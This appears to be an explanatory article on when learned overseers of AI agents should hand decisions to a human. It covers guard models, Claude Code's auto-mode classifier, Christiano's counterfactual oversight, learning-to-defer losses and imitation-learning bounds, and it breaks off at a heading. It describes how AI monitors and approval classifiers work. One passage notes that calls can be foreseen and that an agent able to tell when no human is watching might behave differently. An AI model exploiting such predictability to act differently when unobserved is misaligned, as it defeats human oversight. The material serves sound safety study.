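# When a learned overseer should call on a human

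## What it means for a learned system to call a human

A learned overseer is a trained model that approves, rejects or chooses actions in place of a human, based on its prediction of what the human would do. It decides most cases alone and hands the rest to the human. Each handoff is a call, though papers also use the terms query, deferral and request for help. The subject draws on research into classifiers that pass hard cases to a doctor or a judge, robots that learn by watching a person, and agents, which are programs that use large language models to carry out work on a computer.

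Suppose a company has an agent tidy its file server. The agent may propose something harmless, such as writing a scratch file, or something irreversible, such as deleting every user's home directory. If a supervisor had to approve every command, the agent would save little time. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a guard model built for this situation. Before a command runs, the guard receives the command, the user's task, the type of application, the record of earlier steps and, in some cases, a short profile of the user's attitude to risk. It returns one of three verdicts: execute, ask or refuse. "Ask" sends the command to the user for confirmation. The profile can change the verdict. A cautious user wants to confirm anything irreversible, while a permissive one has approved recurring routine work in advance, so the same command may need confirmation from the first but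 not the second.

The guard predicts its supervisor's decisions only in a loose sense, because it reproduces a written standard adjusted to a user profile. Two language models labelled its training examples using a list of fourteen triggers, and the researchers settled the disagreements. The assistant in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the definition, because it learns from a user's earlier decisions, and those of similar users, which personal data that user would let an agent share.

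An older system followed one human even more closely. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch a game-playing program for four and a half hours and block its disastrous moves. They then trained a "Blocker" to imitate the blocking, and it took over from the human permanently. After that, the Blocker never called a human. Saunders and colleagues recognized that the program under review keeps learning, and so reaches situations that the human never judged. They suggested bringing the human back for further rounds, which a system that can call a human is able to do at any time.

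### What a call costs

For each decision, the system acts correctly, acts incorrectly, or calls a human. Refusing counts as acting here, because a guard that refuses a harmless command has made a mistake without consulting anyone.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) assign a cost to each outcome. A right action costs nothing, a wrong one has an error cost c_w, and a call to a human has a smaller labour cost c_ℓ. If p is the chance that the system is right, acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while calling always costs c_ℓ. Calling therefore has the lower expected cost when p is below 1 − c_ℓ/c_w. If a mistake costs four times as much as a call, the system should call when p is below 75%. This rule assumes that the system knows p and that the human's answer is correct, but a system can misjudge its own accuracy, and a human can be wrong.

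Chen and colleagues count two errors separately: asking about commands that the guard should have executed, and executing commands that it should have asked about. The guard executes a command it hasn't refused only if the probability of "execute", as a share of the combined probability of "execute" and "ask", reaches an adjustable threshold. Raising the threshold makes the second error less common but the first more common. A hospital might set it high and the owner of a private notebook might set it low, without retraining the guard.

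The single figure c_ℓ combines the harm from delay, the interruption to the human and the time the human spends answering, which *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) treats separately. The harm from delay grows with each period the task stays unfinished, and grows faster if the task is urgent. The interruption counts even if the agent later finds the answer and withdraws the question. The delay is shorter if the agent can work on other parts of the task while it waits, so an early call may hold up nothing.

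All these drawbacks depend on who else is calling. Wang and colleagues give the example of two coding agents that work for one person. The agent building a sales report needs the time zone that defines a business day, and the agent building a checkout needs a decision on whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The person answers one question at a time, so whichever agent goes second waits longer.

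The attention a call takes is harder to measure than the time it takes. The work on interruptions that *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) builds on treats attention as scarce and disruption as dependent on timing and context, so two calls of equal length can do different amounts of harm. *Ask Less, Ask Better* sets a budget of user attention for each task and examines how agents spend it. A call can also worsen the answers to later calls. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from the AI company Anthropic, describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep clicking "approve" stop looking closely at what they approve. A constant c_ℓ leaves out this effect.

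Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a learned overseer in wide use. In its auto mode, a classifier reviews the riskier commands, "acting as a substitute for a human approver". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions for individual subscribers and teams would start in this mode. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and turns to the human; if nobody is there to answer, it ends the process. Because this fallback depends on the number of blocks, a single very doubtful command does not trigger it, though the agent may still choose to ask the user.

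### The human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a more radical arrangement well before these products existed. His Arbital article, *Human in counterfactual loop*, starts from three familiar kinds of supervision. A system may run with no human, do what a human tells it ("in the loop"), or run while a human watches and can override it ("on the loop"). Christiano added a fourth, the human in the counterfactual loop, in which the system does what it predicts a human would tell it to do if asked. It actually asks only in rare, randomly chosen cases, perhaps one in 100,000.

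To make the counterfactual prediction, the predictor only has to answer an ordinary conditional question about what the human will reply, given that the human gets this case. This works as long as the predictor cannot tell beforehand whether the draw will send the case to the human.

Even when the system consults the human, it acts on its prediction, and the reply may arrive long after the decision. This is a looser kind of call than the guard's "ask", where the command waits for an answer. It causes no delay, but the human cannot stop that particular action, and the reply can only correct the predictor for next time.

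Christiano claimed several advantages. One person can oversee many machines at once, and the machines can act faster than anybody could review them. Calls are few and no action waits on them, so the human can spend minutes or hours on each, which should reduce human error. For the same reason, a committee or even an electorate could take the human's place. The scheme also helps where nobody can write the goal down in full. A trading program told to buy any asset whose price is expected to be higher tomorrow might buy one that is about to be frozen, or one whose purchase is illegal or shameful. A system that predicts the supervisor well would predict the objection even if nobody had thought to write a rule for it.

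The system's reliability depends on how well it predicts human judgment. If it predicts people very well, Christiano argued, any failure comes either from a rare prediction error or from a mistake the human would have made too. If it predicts them poorly, it will make errors that a human on the spot would have caught. He took some comfort in the fact that such a system at least aims at what the human wants. This points engineers to the predictor as the part to repair, though it doesn't help whoever bears the loss. The case for relying on a hurried human is weaker if the machine has better judgment, and Christiano proposed a way to test this. People would deliberate at length on the recorded circumstances of past decisions, and the test would compare how well the machine and a hurried human predict the outcome of that deliberation.

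Christiano gave two reasons for a learned system to ask a human at all. First, a human who steps in only once a century may have forgotten the job, though one person who covers thousands of machines could stay in practice with a few cases a day. Second, the predictor needs data. A weak predictor may need regular answers, which many similar systems could share, while a sophisticated one can infer a good deal from indirect evidence. For example, it can infer that someone who says "please be careful with those boxes" will object to a plan that drops them.

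*Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), a grant summary from the Future of Life Institute, adds the condition that the human must be able to give useful judgements in domains too complex to reason about unaided. Otherwise, even a perfect prediction of the human's answer would reproduce their confusion. The scheme also still needs a system that cooperates with supervision. Christiano conceded that the predictor is one more part that can fail, but he considered this minor compared with the failure points that any oversight already has.

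### The terms in plain words

The human who receives the call is known as the "expert", whether or not they are skilled. The term comes from imitation learning, which *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. A policy is a rule, which may involve chance, for choosing an action given what has happened so far.

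Some imitation learners keep a list of hypotheses, each a candidate description of the expert. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. For each client she decides on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and she varies her choices from night to night. The learner has to find out how often she says yes to each feature for each client. If each of these twelve frequencies can be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, there are 3¹², or 531,441, hypotheses about her.

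The posterior is the set of weights that the learner gives its hypotheses after seeing the data. For example, with one client and only the Michelin star to consider, the learner might start with equal weights on the hypotheses that the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If she says yes, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to a yes, then rescales the weights to add up to one, giving 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. If she says no the next night, the third weight drops to zero and the other two become 1/2 each. Only the expert's own choices enter this calculation. When the imitator picks the restaurant, it learns nothing new about her, so a system of this design gets all its evidence about her from calls.

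Realizability is the assumption that the true description of the expert is among the hypotheses. In the travel agency example, it holds by construction. If she really wanted a star half the time, no hypothesis would fit, and the weights would drift between 1/3 and 2/3 however often the system called. The assumption would also fail if her choices depended on something no hypothesis includes, such as whether she had expected to be asked. Cohen and colleagues make the assumption easier to satisfy by allowing enormous lists of hypotheses, such as every policy that a computer program can compute. Such a list covers almost any expert in theory, but a working system has to use a far smaller one.

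Learning to defer means training a predictor together with a call rule that accounts for how often the expert is right. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced it as an improvement on rejection learning, in which a model incurs the same penalty every time it declines to decide. They imagine a model that is poor at detecting non-pigmented melanoma, a skin cancer. With a fixed penalty, the model would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide them itself. Learning to defer scores both the model and the human against the correct answer, whereas imitation learning treats the human's choice as the target. Anyone who sets up an overseer has to know which target they want, because a supervisor can approve a wrong decision or reject a correct one.

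The call rule is the procedure that decides whether to call a human. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses the common name "rejector" for a call rule that outputs 0 to keep a case and 1 to pass it to the expert. The call probability, written θ, is the chance that the system calls at this step, given everything seen so far. With a fixed threshold, θ is either 0 or 1 once the system has seen the case, while rules that involve chance give values in between. A triggered call is one made because the rule detected doubt, risk or novelty. A random call comes from a draw that does not depend on the system's doubt, as in Christiano's scheme.

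Coverage is the share of decisions that the system makes without calling a human. An overseer that handles 1,000 commands and calls a human for 40 of them has a coverage of 96%. In the permission assistant of Wu and colleagues, requiring more confidence before the assistant may decide lowers coverage, because more requests go back to the user. High coverage is not good in itself. The Blocker, for example, had full coverage once its human left.

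### Three questions for the designer

The designer must first decide when the system should call a human. Of the systems above, the guard calls when it is uncertain about a single command, auto mode calls when blocks accumulate, and the counterfactual loop calls at random. This choice determines how much human time the system uses and which mistakes get past it.

The overseer itself, the agent under review, or the human might be able to foresee the calls. Anyone who knows Anthropic's rule and has seen two blocks in a row knows that a third will bring a call. An agent that could tell when no human would look might behave differently at those times, and Christiano's predictor must not be able to tell.

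Finally, whether people expect a call can affect their answers. Someone who expects one can set aside time and read up on the case. Someone who has stopped expecting one may no longer be following the work, and someone who expects the hundredth prompt of the day may approve it unread. If the system trains on the answers, it will learn to predict how a prepared, out-of-touch or inattentive person responds, depending on which it has been calling.

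## Calling when the human is more likely to be right

The simplest rule is to call on a human when the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own best answer, falls below a fixed threshold. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 analysed the trade-off between errors and declining to answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's comparison of costs gives a threshold of 1 − c, where c is the labour cost divided by the error cost.

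A threshold helps only if higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the cases where its confidence lies between 0.6 and 0.7, but on only 80% of the cases above that. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 would then hand over the cases it gets right most often. Doku proves that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on the cases the system keeps if and only if the system is never more accurate within a band of confidence scores than on the cases above that band. In a test on film ratings, Doku used the number of past ratings as the confidence score and split the data by date. Accuracy fell three times as the threshold rose, at least as often as when the system declined cases at random. Many old ratings produce a high confidence score even if tastes have since changed.

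Even a confidence score that perfectly tracks the model's accuracy contains no information about the expert. A threshold on that score would send the non-pigmented melanomas that Madras and colleagues imagined to a doctor who is worse than the model at diagnosing them. Three invented cases show the harm this can do.

| Case | Model's confidence | Expert's accuracy | Better choice | Threshold of 0.8 |
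|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.90 | Keep | Keep |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.85 | Call | Call |
| Third | 0.55 | 0.50 | Keep | Call |

Making the better choice in each case gives accuracies of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.55, a mean of 0.783. The threshold gives 0.95, 0.85 and 0.50, a mean of 0.767, because it sends the third case to an expert who does worse than the model. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold high enough to send the second case, where the call is worth making, also sends the third.

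### The combined loss and the optimal rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the classifier and the call rule under one loss, a number that training tries to make small. Let r be 1 if the system calls and 0 if it keeps the case. Let w_model be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and define w_expert in the same way. The loss on one case is then

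(1 − r) × w_model + r × w_expert,

and the system's loss is the average over all cases. Only the party that decides can add to it. If the system calls, the model's answer doesn't matter, however bad it would have been.

Let p be the probability of the most likely answer, given what the model can see, and let e be the expert's chance of being right on such a case. If the system gives the most likely answer itself, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p. If it calls the expert, the expert will be wrong with probability 1 − e. To minimize errors, the system should therefore call when e is at least p and otherwise answer itself. The expert can beat even the best possible classifier, because the expert may have information that the model lacks, such as a patient's medical records.

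This rule assigns no penalty to calling. If each call carries a penalty c, in the same units as an error, the system should call only when e − c is at least p. In the second case above, a penalty of 0.10 leaves the expert at 0.75 against the model's 0.70, so the system should still call. A penalty of 0.20 lowers the expert to 0.65, so the system should decide alone. The break-even penalty is 0.15, the difference between the two accuracies. In the third case, calling was a mistake even with no penalty.

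The threshold of 0.8 also looks worse when each call deducts 0.10 from the score. The optimal rule makes one call and scores a mean of 0.75 after the deduction. The threshold makes two calls and scores 0.70, which is worse than the 0.733 scored by a system that never calls anyone.

Chow's rule is the special case in which the expert is never wrong. If e is 1, then e − c ≥ p becomes p ≤ 1 − c, which is a confidence threshold. If a learned overseer imitates its supervisor, and "right" means "what the supervisor would have said", then the supervisor is right by definition and a threshold on well-measured confidence is the correct rule. Learning to defer can improve on that threshold only where there is a separate standard for what is right, such as a biopsy that settles a diagnosis, or a later discovery that somebody needed the deleted file.

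### Training with an extra output

The designer doesn't know p and e, so the system must estimate them from examples, each with the case, the right answer and the expert's answer. The obvious method is to train one model to do the task and a second to predict whether the expert will be right. The system calls the expert if the expert's estimated chance of being right is higher than the first model's. With unlimited data and sufficiently flexible models, this gives the optimal rule.

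Mozannar and Sontag object that the first model is trained as if it had to handle every case. They describe a population with two groups. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly, while the model can only draw a straight line between classes. A straight line can fit the smaller group, but a model trained alone is fitted to both groups and may not separate the classes in either. If the call rule and the model are trained together, the model can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

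The disadvantage of two-stage training depends on how flexible the model is. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) measures flexibility by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. It proves that for a family of classifiers with VC dimension d, some combination of data and expert makes two-stage training worse than joint training by at least 1/(d + 1). At d = 9, that is at least ten extra errors per hundred cases. This guaranteed gap shrinks as the classifier becomes more flexible, and the first stage can use the many examples that no expert has answered. Two-stage training may well be the sensible choice for a large model with a small record of human decisions.

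Training both parts together is difficult because the combined loss jumps between 0 and 1. A small change in the model's settings usually leaves the loss unchanged, so the standard training method, which follows the slope of the loss, has no slope to follow. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate needs only one addition to an ordinary classifier.

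A classifier with K possible answers produces K scores. Mozannar and Sontag add one more, for "defer". The softmax function turns the K + 1 scores into positive numbers that sum to one, q_1 to q_K for the answers and q_d for "defer". On each training example, the loss includes −log q for the right answer, which pushes that output up. If the expert got the example right, the loss also includes −log q_d, which pushes "defer" up as well. In use, the system picks the option with the highest output, and if that is "defer", it calls the expert.

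On examples that the expert got wrong, this is ordinary classifier training. On examples that the expert got right, the correct answer and "defer" compete for the same total. To see where the competition settles, take all examples that look alike to the model. Each answer k is right with some probability η_k, so −log q_k enters the average loss with weight η_k, while −log q_d enters with weight e. The weights add up to 1 + e. A loss of this form is lowest when each output equals its share of the total weight, so training should arrive at

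q_k = η_k / (1 + e) and q_d = e / (1 + e).

Both have the same denominator, so "defer" is the highest output exactly when e exceeds the largest η_k, which is p. The surrogate is therefore consistent, meaning that it leads to the optimal rule given enough data and a flexible enough model.

In the second case, the two possible answers have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and the expert is right with probability 0.85. Dividing each by their sum, 1.85, gives outputs of about 0.38, 0.16 and 0.46, so the system calls the expert. In the third case, the answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and the expert is right with probability 0.50. The outputs are about 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, so the system keeps the case.

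Consistency alone doesn't make the model specialise. Mozannar and Sontag also give the classifier's term an adjustable weight α on examples where the expert is right, and a lower α lets the classifier neglect those examples. In their simulations of 200 versions of the two-group problem, the joint method with α = 0 beat two-stage training by an average of 6.39 percentage points (95% interval 3.71 to 9.06). With α at 0.5 or 1, it only matched two-stage training. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that the surrogate is consistent only at α = 1, so the theory doesn't cover the setting that produced the gain in this experiment.

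### Why calibration matters

To decide whether a free call is worthwhile, the system only has to rank e and p correctly. When calls have a price, the difference between e and p matters too. Suppose the system estimates e at 0.95 in the second case, when the true value is 0.85. At a price of 0.20, it would compare 0.75 with 0.70 and call. The true figure is 0.65, so the call loses 0.05 on average. The system's estimates are calibrated if they match the actual frequencies, so that the expert is right in about 70 of every 100 cases where the system puts the expert's chance at 70%.

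The trained outputs contain an estimate of e, the expert's chance of being right. Rearranging the formula for q_d gives e = q_d / (1 − q_d), and in the second case 0.46 / 0.54 is about 0.85. But the result is a valid probability only when q_d is at most one half, and the softmax allows larger values. At q_d = 0.6, the formula gives an e of 150%.

Verma and Nalisnick checked how often the estimate of the expert's accuracy exceeds 1, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their simulated expert was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the other five. The estimate exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the 10,000 test images. Even after they lowered these values to 1, the estimates differed from the expert's true accuracy by an average of 7.58 percentage points.

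Part of the trouble is that the correct outputs look odd. If the expert is always right and the model can only guess between two answers, the formulas give 0.25 for each answer and 0.50 for "defer". Pushing "defer" close to 1 leads to the same decision and seems more sensible, but it makes the estimate of e enormous. Verma and Nalisnick replaced the shared softmax with separate yes-or-no outputs, one for each answer and one for the expert. The expert's output is then always a probability between 0 and 1, and the average miss fell to 3.01 points with no loss of accuracy, but the probabilities of the answers no longer sum to one.

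Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) later disputed this diagnosis in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*. They show that the problem comes from a loss that treats "defer" symmetrically with the answers, not from the softmax, and they construct an asymmetric version that gives valid probabilities.

The shared outputs cause a further problem when several experts are on call. The optimal rule hardly changes, since the system compares p with the accuracy of the best expert for the case. But the direct extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss adds a term for every correct expert. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, calculate that if six of eight experts are right about an image, the image counts seven times as much in training as for an ordinary classifier. Experts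 tend to agree on easy images, so training concentrates on those and neglects the borderline cases where the choice to call matters most. Their alternative keeps a softmax for the answers and gives each expert an independent output.

### What the experiments found

Mozannar and Sontag also tried their method with real human labels. CIFAR-10H adds about fifty crowdworkers' answers to each CIFAR-10 test image, and they simulated an average annotator by drawing from these answers. The annotator alone was right 95.22% of the time, two-stage training reached 95.09%, and their best method reached 96.29%. Their best method also called the annotator far more often, on about 48% of the images against 21% for two-stage training. If each call counts as more than roughly 0.04 of an error, two-stage training comes out ahead. A system could be retrained to take this penalty into account, but a comparison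 of accuracies alone leaves it out.

*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) tests a model that first recognises features a person can name, such as "red" and "round", then uses them to reach an answer, such as "apple". The system can call a human about any feature or about the final answer, and each call adds a fixed penalty to the loss. The study simulates experts with accuracies of 100%, 80% and 60%. With a perfect expert and a penalty below 0.05, the system handed over every final answer, so accuracy was perfect but coverage, the share of answers the model gave itself, was zero. The paper describes this as over-reliance, though the optimal rule would do much the same, because when the penalty is small, it is worth calling an expert who is never wrong whenever the model has any real doubt. A designer who sets the penalty too low will get a system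 that calls constantly, and the training loss will not reveal the problem.

Weak experts can be useful if the system knows which cases they handle well. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests its method with three simulated experts built from the CIFAR-10H labels, with enough noise added that each expert was right only 43% to 45% of the time. The test also corrupted the model's images and added a penalty of 0.05 for each call, on top of any error. Compared with the baseline, the method had a lower average loss and higher accuracy, and the experts it consulted were right substantially more often. An expert's overall accuracy is thus a poor guide to whether a particular call is worth making.

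A call rule affects fairness as well as accuracy. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments, a classifier screened tweets for hate speech and offensive language, with a simulated expert who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The classifier's false-positive rate was 0.226 higher for tweets in African-American English, while the expert's gap was only 0.03. Combining the two with two-stage training widened the gap to 0.449. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not significantly reduce the problem, so adding a fair human to a biased model does not guarantee a fairer system.

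### What the model and the expert know together

All the rules so far choose between the model's decision and the expert's. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, argue that this wastes information whenever each has part of the answer. Their example has two yes-or-no features and four labels, one for each combination.

| Feature the model sees | Feature the expert sees | Label |
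|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

The model's feature might summarise a patient's vital signs, and the expert's might come from talking to the patient. If the model's feature is 0, the label is 0 or 1, and the model can only guess. If the expert's feature is 0, the label is 0 or 2, and the expert can only guess too. Each is right half the time, so no call rule based on the model's feature can do better than 50%. An oracle that picked the correct guess whenever there was one would still fail when both guesses were wrong. Anyone who had both features would get every label right.

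The remedy is to ask the expert for information and let a second model combine it with the first model's data. Pugnana and colleagues call this second model the enriched predictor. Its extra input can be the expert's answer, how certain the expert is, the result of a further test or a whole medical report. The rule is to call the expert if the enriched predictor's expected loss is lower than the first model's by more than a cut-off, which can be set from a limit on the number of calls. Learning to defer is the special case in which the enriched predictor repeats the expert's answer.

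A test of the idea used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each of which at least three physicians had checked for four conditions. The task was to decide whether the patient was healthy. In one version, the simulated expert supplied only a verdict of healthy or not, and the new method did no better than learning to defer. All the systems barely beat the expert alone. In the other version, the enriched predictor received the share of physicians who had reported each condition, and accuracy was up to about 5% higher than with learning to defer.

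This supports the objection, with two reservations. The gain was largest at 10% coverage, when the system consulted the expert on nine images in ten, and the combination beat both the human and the machine only at 5% coverage or less. The richer input also pooled several physicians' opinions, which a single person on call could not supply, so some of the improvement may come from having more doctors rather than from asking a better question.

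The remedy would let an overseer overrule the human, because an enriched predictor uses the expert's answer only as evidence. Under learning to defer, that answer is final. Overruling the expert may be acceptable for reading X-rays, but a supervisor who refuses permission to delete a directory expects the refusal to hold.

According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), combining human and AI judgments helps only if the two make different errors and there is some way to exploit the difference. One way is to merge labels from human and AI raters, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls hybridisation. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people and an AI check the factual claims in AI outputs. Combining their ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than relying on either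 alone, so a rule based on the model's confidence can do well when people are good at cases that are hard for the model. Showing people the AI's search results and evidence improved their accuracy and encouraged appropriate trust, whereas showing its explanation, confidence and verdict led them to rely on it too much. An expert who relies too much on the model is likely to repeat its errors, so calling that expert adds little.

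Most of this work also assumes that the expert's probability of being right, e, depends only on the kind of case, and not on the time of day, the workload or the time since the last call. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. A similar fall would lower e for the expert in the second case from 0.85 to about 0.74. With a penalty of 0.10 per call, calling would no longer be worthwhile, but a system that had learned the expert's early-morning accuracy would keep doing it.

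## Calling when plausible models of the human disagree

A system may give two actions nearly equal probability because it has not yet learned how the expert chooses, or because it has learned that she picks each about half the time. A confidence threshold triggers a call in both cases, since the more likely action has a probability near 0.5. Calling both times makes sense if the system has to match her answer on every occasion. If it only has to pick each action as often as she does, it gains nothing from a call once it has learned those frequencies.

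Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator, which they illustrated with the travel agent, that distinguishes between these situations. The more its plausible hypotheses about the human disagree, the more it calls on her.

### From a posterior to a call

Before each action, the imitator ranks its hypotheses, or models of the expert, by posterior weight and drops the implausible ones. The designer sets the cut-off, α, between 0 and 1. The imitator keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all heavier ones.

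Suppose there are four models, M1 to M4, and two possible actions, A and B.

| Model | Weight | Weight as a share of itself and all heavier models | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.60 = 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| M2 | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| M3 | 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.98 = 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| M4 | 0.02 | 0.02 / 1.00 = 0.02 | any | any |

The imitator keeps M1 and M2 when α = 0.1, and also keeps M3 when α = 0.05. It excludes M4 at both values, so M4's predictions don't matter.

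For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. With M1 and M2, that is 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B. The imitator therefore takes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.1, and spends the remaining 0.1 on a call. This remainder is θ, the call probability:

θ = 1 − (the sum, over all actions, of the lowest probability among the kept models).

Keeping M3 lowers the figure for A to 0.5, so θ rises to 0.4. The imitator then calls at random in about four out of ten such situations. These are still triggered calls, because the probability of a call depends on how far the models disagree.

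Suppose that every kept model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each. The two minimums add up to one and θ is zero, so the imitator picks A or B at random without calling. The expert's own randomness does not count as doubt. If instead one kept model is certain of A and another with equal weight is certain of B, both minimums are zero and the imitator always calls. The average forecast is 50/50 in both cases, so a rule based only on the average could not distinguish them.

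Each answer changes the posterior, and therefore the chance of another call. Suppose α = 0.05, the imitator calls, and the expert chooses A. Multiplying each model's weight by the probability it gave to A yields 0.54 for M1, 0.24 for M2 and 0.04 for M3. M3's share is then 0.04 / 0.82, or 0.049, just below the cut-off, so M3 drops out and θ falls to 0.1 the next time the same situation comes up. If the expert chooses B instead, the products are 0.06, 0.06 and 0.04, so M3's share rises to 0.25 and θ stays at 0.4 or more.

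Using the lowest probability also limits what the imitator does on its own. Suppose M1 is the true description of the expert, so that she takes B with probability 0.1. At θ = 0.4, the imitator takes B itself with probability 0.1, and she takes it on a call with probability 0.4 × 0.1, for a total of 0.14. This is 1 + θ times her frequency, and no action can exceed that multiple as long as the imitator keeps the true model. The true model gives probability zero to any action she would never take, so the imitator never takes it either.

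### The simulated travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulation of the travel agency, with about half a million models of the agent. At most one of the three clients asked for a restaurant on each step. One client asked on a quarter of the steps and each of the others on a sixteenth, leaving nothing to decide on the other five-eighths. Clients quit once the restaurants chosen for them so far were more than 100 times as likely under some other set of tastes as under their own. For example, a client who insisted on a Michelin star would quit at the first restaurant without one.

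With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made 486.75 ± 52.63 calls in 32,768 steps across 20 runs with different random seeds. No client quit in any run. About 12,300 of the steps would have included a request, so the agent answered roughly one request in 25 and the imitator handled the rest.

An α this low makes the imitator very cautious. After 1,000 steps of one run, the model with nearly all the weight gave one combination of features a probability of 0.22 for the second client. A rival with about one four-millionth of the weight gave it 0.11. The imitator still kept the rival, so it used 0.11 and put the difference toward the probability of calling the human.

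The experiment shows that the method can work with few calls, though the conditions were favorable. Realizability held, the agent's habits for each client never changed, and the features were independent, which let the imitator learn about each separately.

### What the theorems guarantee

Most earlier theory on imitation assumes a world that restarts. Cohen and colleagues compare this to a learning driver who gets a new car after every crash. Their own theorems cover a world that never resets, and they place no limit on how the world responds to actions. In exchange, they need realizability, with a finite or countable list of models and a starting weight w above zero for the true one. If |A| is the number of available actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all future steps is at most

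s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

A sum of infinitely many terms can stay below a fixed number only if the terms shrink, so the calls must become rarer, though they need not stop. If θ fell as one over the square root of the step number, for example, the sum of cubes would be finite but the calls would continue forever. The bound also limits the expected number of calls in the first t steps to at most s^(1/3) × t^(2/3), which grows fourfold when the number of steps grows eightfold.

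The cube arises because the imitator sees the expert's choice only when it calls. For an ordinary Bayesian predictor, which sees every outcome, the theory limits the sum of its squared disagreements. The imitator calls with probability θ, which adds a third factor of θ.

The other guarantees require the true model to stay among the kept ones. The probability that it always does is at least 1 − α/w. This is because the reciprocal of the true model's weight starts at 1/w and its expected value never rises, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. If α is a hundredth of w, the imitator keeps the true model forever with a probability of at least 99%.

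Given that it does, and that α is below w, three further results hold:

- The imitator's own action probabilities approach the expert's. Add up the differences over all actions at each step and cube the total. The expected sum of these cubes is at most s / (1 − α/w).
- The course of events stays close to what it would have been with the expert in charge. Cohen and colleagues measure the gap by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. Over t steps it is at most s^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w), so the gap per step tends to zero.
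- An event that would have been very unlikely with the expert in charge stays unlikely with the imitator. As the event's probability under the expert shrinks to zero, so does the bound for the imitator, though far more slowly.

Unlike earlier theory, the last result does not assume a limit on how bad an event can be. Cohen and colleagues argue that a rise in an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% should worry people far more than a rise from 1% to 2%, because people keep the worst events rare for good reason.

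The results about the course of events and unlikely events also need the paper's fairness condition, which says that neither the world nor the expert may respond to the record of who chose which past action. An expert who answers less carefully after a long run of calls breaks this condition. Because a model may depend on the whole history, the list could include a model of such an expert. The limit on calls would then still hold, but the assurance about unlikely events would be lost.

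The constants are enormous. If the models in the travel agency start with equal weights, w is 1/531,441, there are 17 possible actions, and s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The experiment had only 32,768 steps, and θ³ can't exceed 1, so the theorem gives no tighter limit than the number of steps itself. The bound on unlikely events is also very loose. It falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the expert is below about e^(−(t²s)^(1/3)). In the travel agency the exponent is around −6 × 10¹⁹, so the bound is informative only for events the expert would, for all practical purposes, never let happen.

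A designer can't fix this by choosing α well. Lowering α protects the true model but raises the limit on calls with the cube of 1/α, and since α must stay below w, the limit grows roughly as 1/w⁴. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and do not know whether a better proof would remove it. They suggest starting with a run of consecutive calls. If half the models confidently predict one action and half another, a single answer nearly doubles the weight of the true model, so a short run could raise w a lot. It would help little if each rival model agreed with the expert almost all the time and disagreed with her at a different moment from the others.

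### The dispute over the number of calls

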